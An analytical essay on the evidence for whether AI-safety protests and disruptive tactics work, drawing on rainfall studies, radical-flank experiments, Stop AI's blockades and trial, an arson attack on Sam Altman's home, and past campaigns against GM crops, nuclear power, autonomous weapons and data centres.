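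Wasow matched counties on size, racial make-up and other things he could measure, but activists may still have protested near places that were already shifting towards the Democrats. That could explain the 1.6 points, and it is the problem that using rainfall data is meant to solve. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the effect held up in all five versions of his analysis.

His evidence on salience is more relevant to the AI campaigners, whose theory depends on getting voters to care more about an issue on which many already agree with them. In December 1962, about 5% of Americans called civil rights the country's most important problem. By mid-1963 it was 48%, and then it fell almost as fast as it had risen. Front-page headlines about civil rights rose and fell with the protests. They also rose when Congress debated civil rights bills, so protesters weren't the only cause. But presidential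 campaigns don't explain the spikes, because attention was flat or falling before each election.

When protests lead to laws, they usually do so by drawing public attention. This is hard to see in vote counts but easy to follow in Selma, where state troopers beat marchers in March 1965. Attention jumped, and the Voting Rights Act became law that August. This sequence of events is weaker evidence than a comparison between counties where it rained on the day of a protest and counties where it didn't. But it suggests that lawmakers have to act quickly, because public attention may last only months.

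| Protest | How researchers isolated the effect | Estimate (standard error) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Rain | Republican vote share up 1.6 points (0.7) | Neighbouring counties share weather |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Rain | Environmental support up 0.9 points (0.5) | Weak evidence for the steps leading to health |
| Women's March, 2017 | A mixture of weather measures | Women's vote share up 2.5 points (0.6) | Rain alone did not predict attendance |
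| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Rain | Democratic vote share up 2.7 points (1.2) | Rain at other times also predicted votes |
| Nonviolent civil rights protests, 1960s | Matched counties | Democratic vote share up about 1.6 points (p < 0.0001) | Places may have differed in unmeasured ways |

The first four estimates compare places with different weather. Rain only makes a rally smaller, so these estimates measure the effect of higher turnout. The full effect of holding a rally, compared with not holding one, is probably larger.

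### Could rain change votes in some other way?

All the rainfall estimates assume that rain on the day affected later events only through the protest. Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, argues that this assumption is doubtful in every study that uses weather this way. From 289 studies, he collected the variables that researchers had linked to weather, each of which is a possible alternative path from rain to votes. He says the studies undermine each other. If one economist uses rain to study rallies and another uses it to study incomes, the first has to assume that rain doesn't affect votes through incomes, even though the second has shown that rain affects incomes. The published paper lists 194 of these alternative paths, up from 137 in the early version discussed in *Piranhas in the rain* (2020). Mellon calculates that many are strong enough to overturn published results.

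The best reply is to test whether rain on other days has the same effect. Most of the paths on Mellon's list should work on any wet day in April, so if one of them explains the Tea Party result, rain on other dates should predict votes too. Madestam and colleagues tested dates from 1980 to 2008, and none produced a combined effect as large as the day of the rallies. Rain on the day of the rallies also didn't predict how counties had voted in 2008. Hungerman likewise reports that rain on days in April 1970 other than Earth Day had no effect on children's health. These checks are convincing against general objections to using weather, and studies can fail them, as the Black Lives Matter case shows. They can't rule out a path specific to the date, such as rain on the tax deadline putting people in a bad mood about taxes.

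Madestam and colleagues themselves raise two further possibilities. A wet rally is less fun, so those who attend may go home less inspired, and television crews may stay away. In either case, the rallies would still have mattered, but the figure of 12.6 votes per protester would be wrong because the rain changed more than attendance. For that reason, they also report the difference between wet and dry counties without dividing it by attendance.

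These estimates can also seem more certain than they are, because rain and political trends both affect whole regions at once. If a storm happens to cover several states that are turning Republican, hundreds of counties will seem to confirm what is really one coincidence. In simulations for *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015), standard tests found an effect that wasn't there in up to 99% of cases. The Tea Party and Earth Day studies allowed for this by treating counties in the same state as related. Rain on random dates provides a check here too, because rain on those dates is also clustered by region. Dickens concludes from this check that the Tea Party study probably overstates its certainty a little and the Earth Day study does not.

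### Dickens's review

Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* finds moderate evidence that protest affects public opinion, public debate and voting, and mixed evidence that it affects policy. In the discussion under *Protest movements*, a reader objected that the group had graded each conclusion by the number of studies supporting it, which would favor conclusions backed by many weak studies. A 2024 review by Shuman and colleagues sorts findings by the kind of protest, the audience and the outcome, but Dickens thinks it makes more claims on weaker evidence. A 2021 analysis by Orazani and colleagues, mostly of experiments, found that reading news articles about nonviolent protests made people more sympathetic to the cause. However, readers in an experiment don't see the other side's reply, and may have forgotten the article by the next election.

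Dickens set aside all of this evidence except natural experiments that measured real-world outcomes. In these studies, chance events such as the weather stand in for random assignment. Five studies qualified, and three remained after he excluded the Black Lives Matter result and the violent protests. Combining the three, he estimates that nonviolent protest raised support by 1.6 percentage points (standard error 0.5). Using only the Tea Party and Women's March studies, he estimates that if another 1% of the population protests, the side they favour gains 12 percentage points of vote share (standard error 4).

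The first of those averages combines Republican votes, votes for women and opinions about the environment, with Dickens using the environmental opinions as a stand-in for votes. It is therefore unclear what the 1.6 points measure. The average is better evidence that the effect is usually positive than of how big it is.

He also worried that researchers who found no effect might not have published, so he added one imaginary study with no effect for every real one. That halved the estimates, to 0.8 points (standard error 0.4) for support and 6.4 points (4.0) for vote share per 1% protesting, and the vote-share estimate was no longer clearly different from zero. This is a harsh test, since there is no sign that so many studies are missing, but it shows how much the estimates depend on a handful of papers.

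Dickens is 90% confident that protests work "in certain contexts". He had donated to PauseAI US and says he would prefer to find that protests work. He did not fix his method in advance, but he publishes a list of the changes he made, some of which strengthened his result and some of which weakened it. His 90% seems about right, perhaps slightly high, for the claim that large peaceful protests can win votes. He is more cautious about what this implies for a group like PauseAI.

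### The 3.5% figure

Protest organisers often quote a more encouraging figure, 3.5%. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth studied campaigns since 1900 that tried to topple a government, expel an occupier or win independence, and found that none had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at the campaign's peak. Chenoweth has since pointed out exceptions, including Bahrain's 2011 uprising, and describes the figure as a rule of thumb about the past.

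The 3.5% figure is a poor guide for AI campaigners. It comes from campaigns to remove a ruler, which only has to happen once, whereas a treaty limiting training runs would have to survive changes of government and be enforced in several countries for years. The figure also doesn't establish that reaching 3.5% caused rulers to fall. A movement that can get that many people onto the streets usually already has the support of most of the country, so its size may be a sign that the government was about to fall. This is the same problem as with the climate protests and emissions, and here there are no rainfall data to help separate cause from effect.

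In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people, roughly 30,000 times the highest turnout estimate for any of the San Francisco marches. But 3.5% isn't a minimum for changing policy. The Tea Party rallies drew less than 0.3% of Americans and still affected votes.

Wasow cites an older finding by Stephan and Chenoweth that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 53% of the time and violent ones about 26%. This compares peaceful protest with violence, so it doesn't help anyone choose between marching and lobbying.

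### From national movements to a few hundred marchers

Dickens applied his findings to AI in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025). He was "pretty confident" that peaceful demonstrations like PauseAI's have a positive effect, but less confident about small ones, for which he had found no good evidence. He saw the lack of any big visible result over the previous year as a weak reason to lower his estimate. He still planned to give PauseAI US $40,000, partly because it organises letters to Congress, which he thought might be its most important work.

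The lack of a national movement may be a bigger obstacle to his inference than the size of the protests. The average Tea Party rally had about 815 people, two to four times the crowd at the July 2026 march in San Francisco. But the Tea Party held more than 500 rallies on one day, and even someone at a rally in a small county was joining a movement that was on the news everywhere. The rainfall studies measure what one more person adds in those conditions, not what that person adds to a march that most of the country never hears about.

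Rain also mainly deters less committed people, who may be the most valuable to have at a rally because they have friends who aren't activists. Madestam and colleagues note that this could make their estimate higher than the effect of an average protester. Many people at an AI march belong to a group that campaigns on AI all year, and would come in any weather.

Supporters of small protests reply that large protests begin as small ones. The Tea Party did start with a few small local protests in February 2009. But those came days after a television presenter's rant had made the idea famous, and within two months hundreds of thousands of people were marching. AI protests have gone on since 2023 without anything similar, even after the alarming news of summer 2026.

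The movements in these studies also had advantages that AI campaigners lack. They were popular enough to fill streets across the country, so, as Dickens points out, their aims can't have been far outside normal politics. Tea Party supporters could vote Republican in 2010, but someone who leaves an AI march worried about superintelligence may find that the candidates don't differ on it. The civil rights marchers gained most, according to Wasow, when police or vigilantes attacked them on camera, whereas San Francisco's police closed the streets so that the AI marchers could pass.

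None of these researchers measured what companies did. Their results support the claim that protest can influence elections and perhaps legislators, so they are more relevant to the treaty rallies of November 2026, or to Irreplaceable's walkouts in 50 cities and campuses, than to a hunger strike aimed at getting Anthropic to stop training.

It would be very hard to tell from election results whether the AI marches work. Suppose a San Francisco rally would draw 150 people in dry weather and half that in the rain, and each protester adds 12.6 votes, as in the Tea Party study. Rain would then mean about 950 fewer votes, or 0.1% of the city's population of more than 800,000. Even with 2,758 counties to compare, the Tea Party study had a standard error three times the size of that effect.

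## Do blockades and other disruptive tactics help or harm the cause?

A small movement may turn to blockades because five people locking a company's front door are more likely to make the news than a few hundred on a lawful march. But a blockade may also put off people who would have sympathised with the march. Social psychologists call this trade-off the activist's dilemma. It arises even when a protest is nonviolent, because a blockade still gets in people's way.

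### Support for the group that disrupts

In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments comparing reactions to more and less extreme protests. They counted a protest as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalism. The total sample was 3,399, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its actions were more extreme, and in five they also supported its central cause less. The later experiments suggest that support fell because people thought the extreme actions were immoral, felt less connected to the movement and so identified with it less.

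People who shared the protesters' politics weren't much more forgiving of disruptive tactics. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Willer teaches, conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists after reading that the activists had blocked a clinic's entrance. Liberals reacted the same way to protesters who held up cars taking Trump supporters to a campaign event. AI campaigners therefore can't count on people who share their worries to excuse a blockade. Activists may not realise this. In a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they believed such tactics would win support.

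### Support for the moderates

A movement's more extreme groups, such as those that use disruptive tactics, can also raise or lower support for its moderate groups. This is called the radical flank effect. The moderates may gain support because they seem reasonable by comparison, or lose it because the public doesn't distinguish between the groups.

The idea came from the civil rights movement. Social Change Lab cites a 1984 study by Haines, who found that white donors gave more to moderate Black organisations in the 1960s as more radical ones became prominent. But this kind of history can't show whether the radicalism or the moderates' success came first. A group might turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already getting all the attention, and the rival's success would then look like a result of the radicalism.

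Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem with two experiments on a total of 2,772 people. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. Some participants, chosen at random, read that the first group held peaceful marches, while others read that it used radical tactics. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate.

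In the first experiment, on animal rights, radical tactics reduced average support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, while support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25. The radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. In the second experiment, on climate change, support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2, and willingness to act for it, such as by signing a petition, rose from 48.9 to 53.1.

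These gains in support for the moderate group are small, about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. If you picked at random one person who had read about radical tactics and one who hadn't, the first would be more supportive of the moderate group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the tactics made no difference.

Simpson and colleagues also varied the first group's goals separately from its tactics. In the animal rights experiment, a radical goal (ending all use of animals for food) reduced support for the group even more than radical tactics did. But radical goals had no clear effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. If the same is true of AI, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban won't make PauseAI look moderate, though Stop AI's blockades might.

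PauseAI may benefit less than the moderates in these experiments did. The fictional radicals went much further than Stop AI has, pouring animal blood and entrails over delivery trucks or throwing stones and bottles at oil company employees' cars. Participants also read about the two groups back to back, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge would make the contrast more obvious. Someone who hears about PauseAI months after hearing about a blockade may remember only that AI protesters block doors.

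Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, found a less consistent pattern using fake newspaper articles. In a British experiment about a university campaign for sustainable food, with 485 people, the presence of radicals increased support for the moderates. In an American experiment about fracking, with 455 people, its only effect was to reduce support for the radicals.

### A real blockade, on the M25

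*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) tested for a radical flank effect in a real campaign. In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. The pollster YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people just before and just after. According to Social Change Lab, which ran the study, support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support tended to rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

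Social Change Lab points out that a rise of 2.6 percentage points is equivalent to 1.75 million people, but the blockade probably caused only part of it. Each additional point of awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth (standard error 0.03), and average awareness rose by 0.21 points. If both figures are in the survey's own units, the blockade accounts for about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in average support.

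COP27, the United Nations climate summit, may explain much of the rest, since it began the day before the blockade. It could also explain the link with awareness, if people who followed climate news closely heard more about all the climate groups. Social Change Lab replies that those people should then have become more supportive of climate policies too. Support for climate policies did rise overall, but no faster among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The reply is reasonable, but it also means that the blockade didn't visibly increase support for the policies that Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth both want.

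### Can a blockade help the moderates and still hurt the cause?

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Feinberg and colleagues measured support for the movement that did the blocking, while the radical flank studies mostly measured support for a separate group that wasn't involved. A blockade by Stop AI could make it less popular while making PauseAI more popular.

The studies disagree about whether disruptive tactics reduce support for the cause itself, which matters more for reducing risk than either group's popularity. Feinberg and colleagues usually found that they did. Simpson and colleagues found no loss of support, and neither did Nylund and colleagues in their studies of 178 Australian students and 511 British people, described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). For the M25 protests, greater awareness of Just Stop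 Oil was associated with slightly lower support for climate policies, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Study | Support for the disruptive group | Support for a moderate group | Support for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues, six experiments | Lower in all six | Not reported | Lower in five of six |
| Simpson and colleagues, two experiments | Lower in both | Higher in both | No change found |
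| Ostarek and colleagues, survey before and after | Not reported | Higher among people who became more aware of the blockaders | No clear link with awareness |
| Dasch and colleagues, two experiments | Lower in the American one | Higher in the British one | Not reported |
| Nylund and colleagues, two studies | Lower | Not reported | No loss found |

One possible explanation is that everyone in Simpson's experiments also read about a moderate group with similar aims. This may have protected the cause by giving people who disliked the radicals another group to agree with. If so, blockades are riskier for a cause whose moderates are little known. Many people could see on the news that police had led Stop AI members away without ever having heard of PauseAI.

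Ozden, who co-wrote the Just Stop Oil study, raises a different objection to the experiments in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, which is that they show every participant a protest, whereas in real life far more people hear about a blockade than about a march. Suppose 10,000 people hear about a march and 5% of them, or 500 people, become more supportive. If 100,000 people hear about a blockade and only 1% become more supportive, that is 1,000 people, even though the blockade is less persuasive. But if the blockade instead makes 1% less supportive, it puts off 1,000 people, and the extra coverage has made the harm worse.

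The argument therefore depends on whether hearing about a blockade leaves people more sympathetic than hearing nothing. Comparing a blockade with a march can't tell us that. The evidence from Just Stop Oil isn't encouraging. Over 92% of British adults said they had heard of the group, but awareness of it wasn't associated with support for climate policies. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* likewise found that the group got a lot of media attention but had limited success beyond that.

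### Stop AI's blockades and the trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI. They formed Stop AI because they both wanted to use direct action, which, according to Morgan, PauseAI does not allow.

The group's most consequential blockade took place on 22 February 2025, when protesters chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. According to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026), police told them they could keep protesting on a public sidewalk a few feet away, but they refused to move. Police cited the protesters and cut off the chain. KTVU reported three arrests.

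Golden Gate Xpress' *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji* reports that about 35 people attended. They were protesting the risk of human extinction, but they also wanted a federal investigation into the death of Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The medical examiner had ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute. Most of the article is about Balaji, so its readers learned fairly little about why Stop AI wants a ban.

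Stop AI hoped the resulting trial would do more. In November 2025, an investigator for the public defender walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and served him a subpoena to testify. The group claimed credit and said ordinary jurors would consider the threat of extinction for the first time in history.

Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old former college professor, was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that can excuse a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the 2023 pause letter, testified as an expert witness.

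The jury convicted Kaufmyn in June 2026 on all four misdemeanour counts: trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, her lawyer said the judge then dismissed the business interference count on free speech grounds. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. The jurors could have found Russell convincing about the danger of AI and still convicted her because they doubted that chaining a door would protect anyone.

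The trial had mixed success in getting attention. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) notes that no other news outlet came to the group's press conference before the hearing. Kaufmyn's jail term, which began on 14 August, attracted more attention, and IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described her as the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. By then, she had said that the group was shifting its focus from company executives to City Hall because only legislators can make the companies stop.

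In a similar protest on 10 August, 13 students occupied OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington for about two hours before they were removed, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

Stop AI also continued to target companies. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the group's members blocked the entrance to Anthropic's headquarters. Police arrested four of them at the building owner's request and then cited them, KTVU reports. None of these blockades could have stopped a company from training a model, because the training runs in data centres elsewhere. Their value therefore depends almost entirely on how other people respond.

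### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

Stop AI's widest coverage was unwanted and came in late 2025, after a dispute with a member named Kirchner over the group's message. That autumn, members had elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who thought that talking only about extinction made people "shut down". Kirchner opposed the change of message and stormed out of a planning meeting in November. A leader of the group said Kirchner punched him during the dispute. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, who disappeared within days.

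Kirchner's former colleagues feared he might attack OpenAI, so they warned the company and the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and he was still missing in July 2026. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that when a friend last saw Kirchner, Kirchner said he was done and that it was too late for nonviolence.

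Kirchner's reported words don't show what he intended to do, and Stop AI acted responsibly by expelling him and warning others. But the case shows how hard it can be to keep a movement nonviolent. A group that believes everyone may die within a few years will attract some people who think sit-ins aren't enough. The same could happen to a lawful group, and Stop AI's founders had left PauseAI because they wanted stronger methods.

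The group kept its new approach after the episode. A year later, its members sang outside Anthropic that without a halt to the AI race "we kiss our privacy goodbye", KALW reports. Before her trial, Kaufmyn asked Kirchner on a livestream to get in touch.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, according to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026), a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. No one was injured at either place. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, whom prosecutors accuse of both acts. He faces state charges, including two counts of attempted murder,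 and federal charges.

The authorities say the suspect in the attack at Sam Altman's home acted out of opposition to AI. Police found a document on him that warned of "our impending extinction" and, they say, threatened Altman and executives at other companies. His lawyer blames a mental health crisis and calls the case a "property crime, at best", according to WOKV's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* (2026).

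WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reported that Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May and that a judge ordered a mental health evaluation. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported on 8 July that a judge had just set the date for a preliminary hearing, so neither account had yet been tested at trial.

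The man charged in the attack had a slight connection with PauseAI. According to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), PauseAI said he had no role in the group but had joined its Discord server about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, and one had been flagged as "ambiguous". This is PauseAI's own account, but it is more believable because it was awkward for the group to disclose. Posting on an open forum isn't evidence that the group encouraged an attack.

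Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that investigators were also looking for a young woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might have helped him.

Campaigners quickly condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate. Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified and that his industry's critics were often sincere, but he asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", as SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026) reports.

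The same article, a story about a firebomb, mentions that Stop the AI Race had recently demonstrated peacefully outside OpenAI and Anthropic. Mentioning a lawful march in such a story could start a negative radical flank effect. Simpson and colleagues warn that moderates may lose their advantage if opponents persuade the public that moderates and radicals are one group.

The main evidence that violence can do serious political damage is Wasow's finding that the violent protests of 1968 probably lost the Democrats white votes. That unrest took place in many cities, so one man's attack on a house probably has a much smaller effect. Support for AI protests didn't obviously collapse after the attack. The San Francisco march in July was at least as large as the one in March, though turnout among committed campaigners doesn't measure what everyone else thought.

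Some AI-related violence has motives other than fear of extinction. In April, someone fired 13 shots at a politician's home in Indianapolis and left a note reading "no data centers", according to Omni.

### Should AI campaigners break the law?

Stop AI chose civil disobedience because its organisers think it has worked before. The group says on its website that nonviolent movements can succeed quickly when enough people take part, and that "non-violent resistance is the only answer". Kaufmyn was willing to go to jail if it helped spread the warning. Willer thinks a modern movement could break the law and still win broad support, as civil rights activists did. He says this depends on the target, since people are more forgiving when it seems very immoral. Many Americans who worry about AI also use OpenAI's products, so they may not see the company that way.

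The organisers' reasoning also depends on more people taking part than Stop AI has attracted. Its 2025 blockade drew about 35 people, and about 20 came to its press conference before the trial.

PauseAI's rule against lawbreaking fits a strategy of working with officials. Morgan writes that people in AI safety have traditionally worked with companies and governments, and have been cautious partly because they want to be taken seriously. PauseAI briefs members of parliament, who would probably be less willing to meet a group whose members were awaiting trial. The rule also made it easier for PauseAI to distance itself from the attack on Altman's home.

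Pho sees a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how reluctant they are to take drastic measures. This gap isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because someone can think both that extinction is likely and that blockades would make it harder to pass a law to prevent it.

We don't yet know whether Stop AI helps or hurts PauseAI. The radical flank experiments covered animal rights, climate change, fracking and university food, but not AI groups. Their results are hard to apply to AI because people can't compare two groups they have never heard of. Just Stop Oil was famous throughout Britain, whereas Stop AI has struggled to get noticed even in San Francisco, so it probably has almost no effect on what the general public thinks of PauseAI. The effect could be larger among legislators, technology reporters and AI company staff, who are more likely to know both groups.

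Researchers could test the effect of blockades on public opinion with a fairly cheap experiment. They could show one group a news report of a Stop AI blockade, another a report of a lawful Stop AI rally, and a third nothing about Stop AI. A week later, they could ask all three groups what they think of PauseAI and of a pause on training. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether a blockade is better than no publicity, and waiting a week would show whether any benefit to PauseAI lasts that long.

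## When have campaigns stopped or slowed a technology?

Research on votes and opinions does not settle whether a movement can hold back a technology that powerful companies want to build. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that general-purpose technologies are almost never held back. The Ottoman Empire did without a printing press until 1727 and Japan's shoguns shut out the world for almost 300 years, but neither resisted permanently. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, replies that inventions such as the printing press are poor comparisons for AI, because individual tinkerers developed many of them, whereas a few very large companies are building frontier AI amid competition between the United States and China. He looked instead for feared technologies with powerful backers, and found several that protesters had helped to restrain. He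 adds that even a short delay could matter a great deal.

Five features of a campaign's situation seem to affect its chances:

- visible harm: whether people can already see the damage, or something that looks like it
- a substitute: whether users can get much the same benefit another way
- an open decision point: whether there is a vote, licence or purchase at which outsiders can get somebody to say no
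- allies in government: whether people in office want what the campaigners want
- rivals abroad: whether stopping would hand an advantage to another country

### Genetically modified crops: getting shops and governments to refuse

European campaigners restrained genetically modified (GM) crops without a GM disaster to point to. Environmental groups had questioned the crops since the 1980s, when most Europeans had never heard of them, but had achieved little. GM crops arrived in Europe in March 1996, the same month the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably infected people. News of Dolly the cloned sheep followed in February 1997. Neither BSE nor Dolly involved GM crops, but press coverage of GM food grew and turned hostile. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

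*Go Mobilize*, Harrison's other study, covers this history, drawing on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians. He found no anti-GM protest in those years that drew tens of thousands of people. Small groups got attention with stunts, such as occupying Monsanto's headquarters dressed as superheroes. Others destroyed trial fields, often in secret, to make research more expensive. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though companies also had less reason to run trials once they couldn't get new crops approved.

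In 1997, several governments banned genetically modified (GM) crops that the European Union had already approved. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other big chains had done the same by spring 1999. In June 1999, five governments refused to approve any new GM crop, which was enough to block approvals across the EU for several years. People call this a "de facto" moratorium because no law established it.

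Governments had begun to act before the supermarkets did, so the supermarkets probably strengthened a change already under way. Their withdrawals showed politicians what shoppers wanted. The supermarkets gave up very little, because they could buy ordinary soya and maize instead.

American activists fought the same crops and mostly lost. By 2018, farmers grew GM crops on more than 70 million hectares in the United States and on less than 100,000 in Europe. In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), the sociologist Rachel Schurman and the political scientist William Munro attribute much of the difference to how the food industry worked. A few European supermarket chains sold a large share of the food, much of it under their own names, and competed for shoppers' trust. When one promised to drop GM ingredients, the others came under pressure to do the same. American retailers faced less of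 this pressure, and federal regulators treated GM food much like any other food. BSE may also explain part of the difference, since it was a European crisis.

A campaign can win restrictions without making anyone safer. A reader of *Go Mobilize* objected that nearly all the people with the most technical knowledge think Europe's restrictions on GM crops were a mistake. Harrison agreed that he should perhaps have mentioned the scientific consensus that the crops are safe.

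### Nuclear power: licensing, delay and a new party

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). The movements had similar complaints in the 1970s but got very different results. Kitschelt attributed the difference to how easily outsiders could get a demand into politics and how well the state could carry out its plans.

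Swedish politics was open to the campaigners, and the parties took up the issue and limited the nuclear programme. American campaigners could intervene in licensing hearings and sue. They didn't get a national decision against nuclear power, but they delayed plants, which is very expensive for a company that has borrowed heavily to build one. Rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity were also stopping plants. West German politics was mostly closed to campaigners, so many occupied building sites or went to court, and the result was a stalemate. The French state was closed to outsiders and strong enough to push its plans through, and it kept building.

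The German movement's biggest success came decades later, through a political party. Anti-nuclear activists helped found the Greens, who governed with the Social Democrats from 1998 to 2005 and agreed to phase out nuclear power slowly. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' lives, worth around €73 billion in extra profit to the energy companies. The Fukushima plant in Japan melted down in March 2011. Germans protested in huge numbers, the Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections, and within months she decided to abandon nuclear power. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy more expensive.

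Fukushima can't fully explain Germany's nuclear phase-out, because France and Britain kept their reactors after the accident. Unlike them, Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement and a party that could take votes from the government. It also had other ways to generate electricity, including coal, which kills far more people per unit of power than nuclear energy does. The phase-out is therefore another victory for campaigners that may have done more harm than good.

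American nuclear protesters gained most from procedures that already existed. A company needed a licence to run a reactor, and the law let objectors speak before it got one. Training a frontier model in the United States doesn't require a licence, so AI protesters have no equivalent licensing process in which to object.

### Killer robots: wide support and no binding treaty

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition launched in 2013, has the support of most governments. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when.

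Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN committee's resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). At the convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, Brazil, Austria, New Zealand and four other countries proposed talks on a legally binding agreement. But the conference gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. According to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which cites the Associated Press, campaigners said that Russia, the United States and other leading military powers had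 opposed tougher wording.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Nakamitsu has a point, since government experts had already agreed on elements of possible rules and a binding protocol could still follow. But after 13 years of campaigning, no country has accepted a new restriction under the convention, and armed forces are adding autonomous capabilities.

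Campaigners against landmines won a treaty banning them in 1997 by working with sympathetic governments outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose consensus rule let any member block a decision. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia.

A treaty of that kind would do little to limit frontier training, because American and Chinese companies do nearly all of it. This is a problem for PauseAI's hope that a few willing countries could start and others follow. But a limit on training also needs far fewer signatures, because an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the relevant companies.

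### Data centres: refusing permission to build

In 2026 Americans stopped a great deal of AI construction, mostly over higher electricity bills, noise, and the use of land and water rather than the risk of extinction.

Jefferson Public Radio's *AI Data Center Backlash Goes Local* (2026) reports that in February more than 300 people came to a council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, in a room built for 80. The council voted unanimously to remove data centres from the permitted uses of a site and to restore the park originally planned there. The data centre proposal had been public for less than two weeks. It was small, at 27,000 square feet, but larger projects have failed too.

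Several organisations count these defeats. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers the start of the year, and PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's total for 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) takes its spring figures from a Bloomberg report. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a summer count by the firm Relae. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports the outlet's own survey.

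| Period | Who counted | What they counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | Not given | About $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
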